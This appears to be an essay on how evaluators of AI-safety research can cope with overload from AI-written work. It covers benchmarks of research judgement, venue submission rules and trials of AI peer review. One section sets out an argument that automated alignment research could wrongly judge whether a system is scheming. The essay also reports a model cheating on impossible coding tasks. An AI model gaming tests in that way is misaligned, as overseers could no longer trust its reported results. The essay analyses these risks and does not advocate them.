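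More time would remove only some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9 per cent one did not know of earlier work, and in 6 per cent both found the text confusing. Careful reading could fix most of these. But in 23 per cent the two researchers expected different experimental results, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21 per cent they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. People who know a proposal thoroughly can still disagree about those things.

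AI models did worse, agreeing with the benchmark 41 to 60 per cent of the time. Only the best model, Claude Fable 5, was above chance by more than the margin of error. It scored 48 per cent when it reasoned briefly and 60 per cent when it reasoned at length. It reached 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The models tended to reward proposals for answering the question closely, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

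The same generation of models does very well on tasks that can be judged by a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently a researcher chooses experiments on a fixed problem. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power that the best human experts used to reach the same result, at about a thirtieth of the cost. There is a similar split in political economy, where *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

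*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in four areas went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Like TASTE, this test measures success by agreement with human researchers, so a good idea that nobody in the field had thought of would score poorly. Neither study carried out the proposals to see which were best.

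Readers of TASTE objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models could not search the web and wrote little reasoning. They also could not discuss their choices, so it would be fairer to say that they did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked, a point the authors accepted. These objections limit what TASTE can show about experts at their best. They matter less for overload, because an AISI reader with ten times as many applications would have three minutes for each, compared with ten in TASTE.

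Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind trial. In December 2025 they picked two of 40 proposals written by an AI system, tidied the style, and entered them unlabelled in a selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. Nobody noticed that AI had written either. Two proposals are weak evidence, but a middle ranking against researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and AISI suggests that selectors can no longer assume that a plausible proposal was written by an experienced person.

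### How good research could lead to a wrong safety assessment

Errors matter most in the assessment a developer uses to decide whether to deploy a new AI system. Bowkis and colleagues define an overall safety assessment as an estimate of the probability that the system is not scheming. They argue that automated research could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, even if none of the AI agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

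The argument starts from the difficulty of testing a powerful system, since nobody can safely put it where it could cause a disaster and watch what it does. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activity. People must then judge what the results imply about the real system, and they may get this wrong in systematic ways. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to produce research that people approve of, and the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss.

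AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers do not look for, or use arguments that people cannot follow. They produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. An error might be discovered only when it causes a disaster.

Even if every paper is sound, an assessor can misjudge how much evidence they provide together. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a system is scheming and reads ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, so that they are all right or all wrong together, they provide no more evidence than a single paper. The odds against scheming are then only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33 per cent. Papers by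 agents that share a model, training data and methods are more likely to be connected in this way, and the connection may be hard to detect.

An assessor could rely on a few key papers instead of combining many results, but then the assessment is only as good as the judgement of whoever chose the papers. Bowkis and colleagues see more promise in training agents to do hard-to-check work well, and discuss two ways to train them.

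One approach is to train AI agents on a related task that people can grade. For instance, a developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns the wrong thing. People also can't confirm that it has become better at designing tests unless they can already judge its designs.

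The other is to break a hard question into easier ones that people can answer. Some of these will still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research also has undetected errors, but they claim that automated research will make errors harder to spot. They give reasons for this but no measured comparison. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He argues that companies that want to automate biology or AI development face many of the same problems in judging results, so they will spend heavily on solving them. He adds that alignment may be harder to judge than those fields, and that the solutions could come too late.

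One reader doubted that commercial pressure would help even that much. An investor who can't judge a business plan can still tell an AI system to make money and reward it a year later if it has, but no one can use such a delayed reward for an argument that a system is safe.

### Judging the process when the output is hard to judge

Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it, and this distinction explains much of why an author's name matters to readers. People evaluating a colleague's argument usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. They have less reason to believe this of an AI system, so they must check the argument itself more closely when they know an AI wrote it, and they also have more arguments to check.

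Carlsmith suggests gathering evidence about the AI system instead. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2 to roughly estimate how it would do on level 3. They can also study its internal workings. This would give evaluators something like a track record for the system, and they would not need to know who was using it.

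One reader replied that such a test cannot distinguish a system that does good alignment research from one that does research people like, because the two would differ only where people cannot judge the answers. Another argued that people can usually confirm a gap that a system points out in a theory, but cannot confirm that there are no gaps when it finds none. Carlsmith regards this as a general problem in getting good work out of AI, not just in alignment, as long as the system is not deliberately holding back. Neither side has evidence from conceptual research, where it would matter most.

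People have not done well at judging each other's conceptual work either. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, who complained that a decade of argument had not settled whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another leading researcher. Both had published at length, and their readers had plenty of time. Many newcomers to such a dispute will end up choosing a person to trust.

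Another comment on the essay connects this to entrenchment. The commenter argues that in the sciences, someone with a correct but unpopular idea can keep collecting evidence until opponents have to give in. In philosophy nobody can force opponents to concede, so bad ideas survive. People who hold those ideas are never generally recognised as having poor judgement, and they can rise to senior posts and hire others who think like them. The commenter offers no data, and some good philosophy has displaced bad. But the mechanism can operate without any bias towards famous names, as long as people in the field cannot tell when its senior members are wrong.

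Readers therefore rely most on an author's reputation where results are hardest to check, which is also where that reputation has been tested least. A researcher whose benchmark results are usually wrong will soon be found out, but one who makes strategic arguments can be wrong for years and keep an excellent reputation.

### What trusting a name costs, and what it buys

The most obvious harm is to outsiders. An unknown researcher whose training method tops a leaderboard can point doubters to the score, but one with an equally good argument about why a safety test will fail needs a reader willing to spend an hour on it. If evaluators give that hour only to people they know, they will miss the argument without realizing it.

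Errors by trusted authors are harder to see and may do more damage. A respected group might propose a measure of honesty that other researchers use to train and compare their models. If the measure is flawed, every result built on it inherits the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues raise this problem for measures that AI agents design, but it would also arise with a measure that people adopted because they trusted its author.

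AI also creates a danger that many authors will repeat the same error. For each fault, Chen and colleagues' agents mostly chose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed a technique from a single 2023 paper, and on power seeking, 95 per cent used one family of training methods. If ten well-known groups ask the same model to analyse the same question, they may publish ten papers that share a mistake. The papers would look independent because they carried different names, and a reader who trusted all ten groups would be more confident than one who asked which model each had used.

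One reason to trust authors with a good name is that they have a reputation to lose, which gives them a reason to check their work that an anonymous author lacks. That reason is stronger when errors are more likely to be found. Suppose a careless mistake would do 100 units of damage to an author's reputation if it were exposed, and careful checking takes effort worth 20 units to the author. If other people rerun enough experiments to expose half of all mistakes, the expected damage from carelessness is 50 units, so checking is worthwhile. If they would expose only one mistake in 20, as might happen with a conceptual argument, the expected damage is 5 units and checking is not worth the effort.

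So the risk to an author's reputation works best as a check on replicable results, which evaluators could check anyway. It still helps with other results, because an author who expects to spend a career in a small field has to answer colleagues' questions and can lose standing for evasive answers even if nobody proves a mistake. Someone whose name is on a safety assessment can also be asked years later what they knew. Many researchers also want to be right, whether or not anyone would catch their mistakes.

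### Who earns the reputation when AI did the work

Currently, the people who sign a paper get the credit and the blame for it. In a typical statement on AI use, Baig and colleagues write that they used AI models to write code, search the literature and edit the text, and that they take responsibility for everything in the final version. That promise is only as reliable as the checking behind it, and the TMLR authors who could not explain their papers had signed them too.

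Authorship is also weaker evidence of what a person is good at than it used to be. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents devised and described the training methods, while the team chose the benchmarks and built the safeguards. The study is therefore good evidence that its three authors can set up a fair test, but hardly any evidence that they can invent a training method. An evaluator who funds their next project should know which of these skills it needs.

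Evaluators could also look at the AI model's record. Anyone with access to a model can use it, so this would not favour any particular author. But a model's record on scored tasks is a poor guide to its judgement. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked among the best models on general tests of practical tasks, yet scored near chance on TASTE. A model may also behave differently on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks.

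A model also has no career to protect, so the threat of disgrace can only influence the people who sign its work. That threat does little good if they sign more than they can read.

### What laboratories gain from computing power and unreleased models

People with modest budgets can afford scored research on small models. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs $960, not including graphics processors. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost Chen and colleagues $1,200. The gains also carried over to larger models, so an outsider experimenting on a small model may find something a laboratory can use.

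Size is a greater advantage on larger problems. When the team moved to open models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, it ran 12 agents on each for a week. At the same rate, the agents alone would cost about $8,100 per model. The team also expects some faults to appear only when a system works on a task for days, and testing for those could take many long runs. However, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* finds that computing power was not the main limit on AI-written papers.

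Access to unreleased models is harder for outsiders to buy. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behaviour of an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent on a test covering all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The experiment addresses one of the most important questions in automated alignment, whether a weaker model can align a stronger one, but only someone with an unfinished frontier model can study it in this way.

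Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment either, because they do not have the early version. The result has a score and in principle anyone could replicate it, but in practice readers have to take Anthropic's word for it. Such secrecy moves work on any subject down the table from repeatable to hard to check, and makes the laboratory's name count for more. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Sherburn keeps TasteVal's tasks private so that models cannot train on them, and Baig and colleagues share TASTE on request with AI safety researchers. But a newcomer not recognised as a safety researcher may find it harder to make such a request.

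Early selection can also give researchers access to these resources. Chen and colleagues did their work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so a fellowship can let researchers run experiments that nobody outside can attempt, and those experiments can earn them a reputation that helps with the next application. An applicant who just missed a place may be equally able but have nothing similar to show. A selector who compares their records should ask what each person had access to.

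## Choosing rules that limit or sort submissions

An overloaded venue or fund can take in fewer submissions, or sort them by something quicker to check than their quality. Either rule can help or hurt newcomers even if it doesn't mention reputation, because it changes whose work gets read and what the reader knows about the author.

### Caps and fees

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. In *The AI Slop Overload Does Not Taste Good*, the scientific publisher David Crotty attributes the cap largely to a flood of AI-generated applications. ICLR and arXiv have since announced their own caps.

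A cap on submissions per author may reduce the load less than organisers hope. Suppose 900 authors submit one paper each, 90 submit five each and 10 submit 30 each, for a total of 1,650 papers. A cap of five removes 250 of them, or 15 per cent. If AI later lets all 1,000 authors write five papers each, the same cap allows all 5,000.

Caps limit the advantage of submitting in bulk and make authors choose which papers to submit. Su and Su's ICML study suggests that authors choose fairly well. But a cap restricts senior people most. Under a cap of five, a laboratory head who is named on 20 students' papers must hold back 15 of them or come off the author list. This also affects the students, because the head decides which five go in. Even with a cap, a laboratory with 50 researchers can submit far more than one outsider.

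A fee discourages weak submissions by making each one more expensive. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, an author who values acceptance at five times the burden of submitting needs at least a 20 per cent chance of acceptance to make submitting worthwhile. If AI cuts that burden to a quarter, a 5 per cent chance is enough, and a fee equivalent to the three quarters removed would restore the old threshold.

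The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) charged $100 per paper in 2026, but waived the fee if none of the authors had another submission, which spares a newcomer with one paper. A flat fee with no waiver would favour laboratories, which can pay it out of a budget. A refundable deposit would be fairer to people who submit good work. If a conference returns a $100 deposit when a paper passes a first check, someone with a 90 per cent chance of passing would lose $10 on average, and someone with a 20 per cent chance would lose $80.

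### Endorsement by established authors

First-time submitters to arXiv need an endorsement in their field. A university email address used to be enough for many of them. Since January 2026, they have had to either get a personal endorsement from an established author or both have a university address and already be an author on an arXiv paper in the same area.

Endorsement saves the archive's moderators time by giving the first check to someone else. But an endorser with 20 requests in a month has no more time to read than the moderators did, and will probably approve the people they know. A student in a well-connected group can ask a supervisor, while an independent researcher has to write to strangers. The AI Alignment Forum's membership rule works in much the same way.

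arXiv's rule that computer science surveys must first pass peer review also covers position papers, which include a good deal of conceptual alignment work. Most of the relevant conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so this may reduce the influence of reputation. The author has to wait months for a decision, though, and the reading falls to reviewers who are themselves overloaded.

### Public names and explanatory videos

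The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted several experimental rules at once for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. The conference publishes the list of submissions with the authors' names, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

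Submissions doubled despite the rules, from about 800 in earlier editions to 1,665 on the public list for 2027 in November 2026, though the number might have risen further without the rules. The cap was unlikely to help much, because few theorists write more than five papers for one conference.

Making authors' names public deters careless submissions, because colleagues, employers and future referees can see who submitted them. But this only deters people who have a reputation to lose. A well-known theorist will hesitate to submit an unchecked proof, while an unknown author risks little, so reviewers would have a sensible reason to trust the theorist's paper more. They would also see the name while judging the paper, and Huber and colleagues found that a name can change reviewers' verdicts on identical text.

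The videos deal more directly with authors who do not understand their own papers, like those whom TMLR's editor questioned. But a recorded talk is easier to pass than a conversation, because an author can rehearse a script that AI wrote. Reviewers would also need about 830 hours to watch the videos for 1,665 papers, if each video lasts ten minutes and three reviewers watch it. The videos could still save time overall if they let reviewers spot hopeless papers before starting on a long proof.

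A video also reveals more about an author than a name does, including accent, age and fluency in English. A venue could test understanding without revealing these traits by asking for written answers to a reviewer's questions, though an AI could write those too. A short live conversation would be much harder to fake, but it would take an expert's time for every paper, so it suits a shortlist better than all submissions.

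Changing what authors gain from publishing might do more than any conference rule. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) reports a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and test how well the candidate understands them. Committees that count papers reward authors for submitting in bulk, but under this limit another paper would help a candidate only if it improved their best three. A committee with ten shortlisted candidates would have at most 30 recent works to read.

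The limit does not apply to work from before July 2026. A candidate with a long earlier record can show all of it, while someone who starts a doctorate in autumn 2026 can show only three works. The reason for the exemption is that a paper written before AI could do the work is better evidence of its author's ability. But the exemption also gives established researchers a kind of evidence that newcomers can no longer acquire.

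### How LessWrong came to police AI text

LessWrong publishes much of the alignment work that never reaches a conference, and its moderators argue about their rules in public. According to *Raemon's Shortform*, in mid-2025 the moderators usually had about 30 new users to assess each morning, and sometimes 60. They rejected more than half, and probably more than three quarters, for AI-generated writing. Some of these people had come because chatbots recommended the site. When one user spent 20 minutes asking chatbots where to publish such material, every one suggested LessWrong.

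Many of these early posts were easy to recognise because their authors believed they had discovered an awakening mind in a chatbot. Eight months later, Raemon saw fewer of them and more posts that looked like interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. The experiments sounded plausible at a glance, but the authors usually didn't explain why the results should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of these posts was legitimate.

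This is harder to deal with because beginners' genuine research looks similar. The user Dagon asked why the site would want an AI-assisted post from a junior fellow in an alignment training programme but not from an outsider. Another user proposed a separate channel for students with a lower standard, open by default to attendees of recognised programmes and workshops. That would protect beginners from the flood, but only those already selected by a programme or workshop.

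LessWrong adopted its first rule on AI text in March 2025. It barred first-time writers from using any, but allowed established users to include it if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the post. They were expected to spend roughly a minute or more per 50 words and to avoid the typical style of a chatbot. Moderators can recognise that style but can't see how long an author spent, so in practice the rule became a ban on AI text.

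The moderators enforced the old rule "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users", according to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which announced a new rule in March 2026. For about a year, then, an author's standing affected whether the moderators enforced the rule against them. This is one of the few documented cases of a venue that publishes alignment work treating known authors more leniently as AI text increased. The moderators blamed their moderation setup rather than any wish to favour regulars.

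Under the new rule, authors must put any text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block that names the model. Text that an AI only lightly edited, code, and posts that a person wrote about research done with AI need no label. An automated detector now checks established users' posts in much the same way as newcomers', and rejects a post with too much AI text outside the blocks. The moderators also lowered the score that triggers a rejection.

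A newcomer's first post still needs a moderator's approval, which it is unlikely to get if it consists mainly of AI blocks. An established user can publish the same post and see how readers vote.

The moderators' main reason for the rule is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. A reader may ask why the author is so confident of a claim, only to learn that an AI added the sentence and the author is not confident at all. This matters most for arguments about threats or strategy, where readers take much of the author's judgement on trust. Readers can infer little about that judgement from the name on a post if the author did not choose the words.

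In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, Gwern suggests judging AI text by what a person has done to it. A person must improve the text before an author posts it, unless the author is posting it as a sample of AI writing. This test is closer to what readers care about, but somebody has to read the text to judge whether it has improved, and moderators are short of time for reading.

### Exemptions for people the moderators trust

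Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected to the new rule. He often dictates a rough draft, has an AI turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. By his reading, several of his most popular posts would have needed the label, and he thought readers would take it as a sign that the text was not worth their time. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

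The moderators answered that all four posts he listed were fine and that the detector had scored them zero. They also offered to review heavily edited posts before publication and exempt those whose authors stood behind every claim. Anyone can ask for this, but a moderator has more reason to believe an author whose work they know. One moderator said they would trust AI-assisted writing mainly from people who had written, or obviously could write, several posts that earned more than 100 karma. Exemptions like these can make reputation a factor again after a rule has removed it.

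A good record is an imperfect guide to how well people judge their own AI-edited text. In the same discussion, a moderator said that high-karma users also misjudged theirs, less often than new users but still too often. One author was two thirds of the way through a long series of dictated posts and had noticed no loss of quality when Claude tidied the transcripts. On rereading them, the author found them basically useless for other readers and rewrote nearly every sentence. Dagon argued that labels for AI text measure the wrong thing, and added a shorter version by Claude that he preferred to his own. Raemon found it emptier than the original. Dagon reread it, agreed, and decided that heavy AI use was an acceptable sign of low quality for now.

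Shortly before the new rule took effect, a critic told the moderators that it would require outsiders both to do good automated alignment research and to persuade people to read work with an AI label. The critic added that the people best at this research were not necessarily those already known on the site.

A member of the site's team replied that AI could not yet do such research, and certainly not so cheaply that the main expense would be an expert's time to verify the result and then write it up or "lean on their reputation to get the necessary eyeballs". The team member also thought it more than 80 per cent likely that useful automated research would come from laboratories first.

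The critic suggested letting authors spend karma as a fee, or giving users with at least 100 karma trust that they would lose by posting bad AI text. Both ideas would favour regulars, since newcomers start with no karma. The critic also counted about 12 manual rejections for AI writing in six months, against 507 posts accepted in February 2026, and argued that the site had room to take more risks. That comparison leaves out automatic rejections, which made up most of the total.

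Later in 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that AI agents could do some useful alignment research on problems where results can be scored. The prediction about laboratories held up, because they did the work at Anthropic. But their agents were so cheap to run that an expert's time can now easily be the main cost. An expert with a reputation can still get readers in the way the team member described, but the reply includes no method that would work for an unknown author.

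Unknown authors still have another option under this rule. If they write up the results in their own words, they need no label, however much of the research an AI did. This takes a fluent writer a few hours, but it is harder for people who find English difficult.

### Labelling AI text and leaving readers to choose

The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site that also hosts work on AI safety, relies on labels. At first its moderators asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Some careful authors drew suspicion on themselves by adding a disclosure when they had used AI only for research, or not at all. Others posted low-effort AI text under a reassuring note claiming that they had edited it substantially.

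In July 2026 the moderators stopped asking for disclosure and began labelling posts automatically with Pangram's detector, which they had found "remarkably accurate" in their own cases. A post gets either no label or a label saying it is partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can check the label while drafting and dispute it afterwards. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled, which makes false accusations less likely.

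A label of this kind describes the wording, not the research. One user complained that an author who restates an AI's mistaken reasoning in their own words gets no label, while an author who checks every step but lets an AI draft the prose gets one. Another user replied that he wanted to know whether he was talking to a person, and that readers could judge quality by voting. That is a fair answer for a discussion, but the complaint is more serious for anyone selecting research, because an experiment can be just as badly designed when a human wrote the report.

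Nobody has measured how the labels affect newcomers. Readers may skip labelled posts whoever wrote them, which would affect all authors equally. Or they may make an exception for authors they know, which would make an author's name matter more. The forum could find out by hiding the labels from a random half of readers and comparing how often each half opens posts by known and unknown authors.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

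In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, sometimes fund the outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for its Explorer grants, which support unconventional ideas. The British Academy draws lots among small-grant applications that meet its standard, and the Swiss National Science Foundation does so when its reviewers cannot choose between proposals at the funding cutoff.

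Choosing by lot does not lower quality when reviewers cannot tell the remaining proposals apart, which the NeurIPS experiments suggest is common near the top. If reviewers can still tell them apart a little, a draw ignores that information and lowers the expected quality of the proposals chosen. The hypothetical fund from the earlier calculation shows by how much. Its known applicants' work averages 1 in quality, its unknown applicants' work averages 0, and readers spend one hour on each application.

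| How the fund fills its places | Unknown authors' share | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reader picks the best eighth | 15% | 2.3 |
| Hurried readers who see names pick the best eighth | 0.7% | 1.6 |
| The same readers pick the best quarter, then draw lots | 2% | 1.4 |
| The same readers pick the best half, then draw lots | 13% | 1.1 |
| Hurried readers who see no names pick the best eighth | 32% | 1.4 |

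A random draw from the best half gives unknown authors nearly the share that a perfect reader would, but it lowers average quality by about half a point. A draw from the best quarter hardly helps them, because readers have already used the names in choosing that pool. Hiding the names gives unknown authors more places than either draw, and average quality is at least as high. It even gives them more places than a perfect reader would, because readers make many mistakes and can no longer use the names to correct them.

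Drawing lots also saves reviewers from arguing over proposals they cannot rank. A fund can truthfully tell unsuccessful applicants that they lost a draw, which might discourage them less than a rejection. This matters because applicants who narrowly missed out in the Dutch grant programme often did not apply again. A draw also gives a fair way to measure entrenchment. If winners do much better than losers ten years later, the grant made the difference, because chance alone decided who got it.

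Applicants have mixed feelings about allocating grants by lottery. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed 126 people who had applied for Explorer grants. Of these, 63 per cent found a lottery acceptable for Explorer grants, but only 40 per cent supported using one for other kinds of grant. Most said that the lottery had not changed how long they spent on an application.

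That last answer predates AI that could write a plausible proposal. A lottery gives every proposal that passes the first check the same chance, so someone who can produce ten passable proposals in an afternoon has good reason to enter them all. A fund that uses a lottery therefore needs to limit each applicant to one entry and watch for colleagues who enter variations of the same plan.

### What each rule does to load and reputation

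The table lists the likely effects of each rule. For most rules, no one has compared a venue's decisions with and without the rule, so the entries are based more on the reasoning above than on measurement.

| Rule | Adopted by | Does it reduce load? | Does it change the reputation weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per author | NIH, ICLR, arXiv, STOC | A little, unless more people start submitting | Not directly, but it limits the gain from volume |
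| Fee | IJCAI | Yes, if it is high enough | Not directly, but a flat fee favours authors with budgets |
| Endorsement | arXiv, AI Alignment Forum | Yes for the venue, though endorsers take on the work | Raises it |
| Peer review first | arXiv, for surveys and position papers | Yes for the archive, though conferences take on the work | Lowers it if the conference hides names |
| Public names | STOC | Perhaps, by deterring authors with a reputation to lose | Raises it |
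| Explanatory video | STOC | Perhaps, if it replaces some reading | Probably raises it |
| AI-text detection | LessWrong | Yes | Lowers it if everyone faces the same check, raises it if trusted authors get exemptions |
| Disclosure or labels | EA Forum | A little, because readers can skip labelled posts | Unknown |
| Partial lottery | British Academy, Swiss National Science Foundation | Yes at the final stage, but it may attract more applications | Lowers it, unless readers use names to choose the pool |

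The rules also differ in how long they are likely to last. Detectors work only while AI prose is recognisable, and videos only while AI cannot coach an author through a convincing talk. The EA Forum's moderators were still satisfied with their detector in July 2026, although a commenter on LessWrong's first rule had thought in 2025 that telling AI posts from human ones would be impossible within a few months. Even so, a venue that depends on a detector should have another rule ready. Caps, fees and lotteries do not depend on any weakness in AI, but they need a way to stop one person from submitting under several names. The easiest way is to check who people are, which also gives the venue their names.

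## Using AI systems as reviewers

Caps, fees and lotteries help a venue manage with the experts it has, while AI reviewers could add to the amount of checking. If they can judge work as fast as other AI systems produce it, evaluators will have less reason to rely on authors' reputations. AI reviews are cheap enough to use widely. The largest trial so far cost under $1 per paper, so a fund with 8,000 applications could probably get an AI review of each for less than $8,000. It is less clear which flaws these reviews catch, and whether ten reviews of the same work are more useful than one.

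### One AI review for every paper at AAAI

In autumn 2025 the organisers of AAAI's 2026 conference gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built. It examined each paper in five stages, running code or searching the web where that helped, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day.

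Everyone could see that the review came from an AI. It gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. Each paper still had at least two human reviews in the first phase, and senior committee members could read all of them when deciding which papers advanced to the second.

Authors and committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about one human or AI review. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the widest gaps were 0.67 for finding technical errors and 0.61 for raising points nobody had considered. The AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria: they overemphasized minor issues, contained more technical errors and gave more unhelpful suggestions.

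Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The AI reviews gave no scores and could not get a paper rejected, which may have made authors more generous towards them. People also chose whether to respond, so the sample may overrepresent those with strong opinions.

Of the committee members who responded, 13.8 per cent said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6 per cent said it had not. Nearly half (46.6 per cent) thought it had found something a human reviewer would struggle to catch, and 49.4 per cent thought it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions. The organisers could have tested this by withholding the reviews from a random tenth of papers.

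The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Biswas and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had a language model plant errors in papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered versions.

| Where the error was | Caught by a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
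| Experiments and evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| The paper's story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The stage devoted to significance caught 53 per cent of errors of that kind, but the final review omitted some of them. An AI planted the errors and another AI judged whether the review had found them, so these rates may not hold for mistakes researchers make.

### Improving human reviews at ICLR

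An earlier trial used AI to improve human reviews instead of adding to them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, a randomised experiment on 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025. About an hour after a reviewer in the feedback group submitted a review, an AI system sent private comments on it, which the reviewer could ignore. The system asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to passages that already answered their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks.

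Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 per cent of the control group, so the comments raised the revision rate by roughly 17 percentage points. Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 pairs, though the team had picked pairs where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions.

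ICLR accepted 32.3 per cent of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The trial didn't save anyone time either, since reviewers who revised added 80 words on average and authors wrote slightly longer replies. The AI rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because the team required it to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. It mostly made reviews clearer, which helps authors but does little for an organiser who is short of competent readers.

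### What 45 scientists made of AI criticisms

Neither trial had experts check the AI's criticisms one by one. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to do this for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI agents. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

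| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is too large to attribute easily to chance. The comparison may also favor the AI agents, because Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average. Human reviewers would probably score higher too if they had to pick their five most important criticisms.

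The AI agents did best at laborious checks, such as catching statistical mistakes that people had missed and reading the code. For a paper about using neural networks to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that a reader could not tell which of two methods the paper used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not usually reading code because it takes too long.

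The agents' most common weakness was not knowing what is normal in a field. One complained that particle physicists at CERN had not published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce their analysis. The expert agreed that the detail was missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internal. Agents also criticized papers for omitting things that were in them. One said that an air pollution study had not corrected for a known bias, although the authors had described their correction over several lines.

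But a field's habits can be wrong, and a reviewer who doesn't share them may be useful. The request to the CERN physicists was reasonable by the standards of open science. In alignment, which has few settled conventions, an AI reviewer might help an outsider by judging the work without insiders' views about which approaches are naive. Or it might apply the habits of machine learning and require benchmarks from a paper whose contribution is an argument.

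Developers have released stronger models since, so the error rates in the table are probably out of date. But newer versions do not always review better. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the scientists' ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

### Why AI reviewers' shared blind spots matter

Kim and colleagues also compared criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Pairs of criticisms from different AI agents made the same point about the same part of the paper 21.0 per cent of the time, against 3.1 per cent for pairs from different human reviewers (20.9 and 3.4 elsewhere in the study). Human reviews were longer, so any one pair was less likely to match. Allowing for length, each AI criticism matched about 0.9 criticisms by another agent, on average, while each human criticism matched about 0.3 by another person.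 By this rough measure, the agents repeated each other three times as often as people did, although they came from three different companies.

A single AI reviewer can still find problems that human reviewers miss. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82 per cent of those were correct. The second and third AI reviewers add much less than the first.

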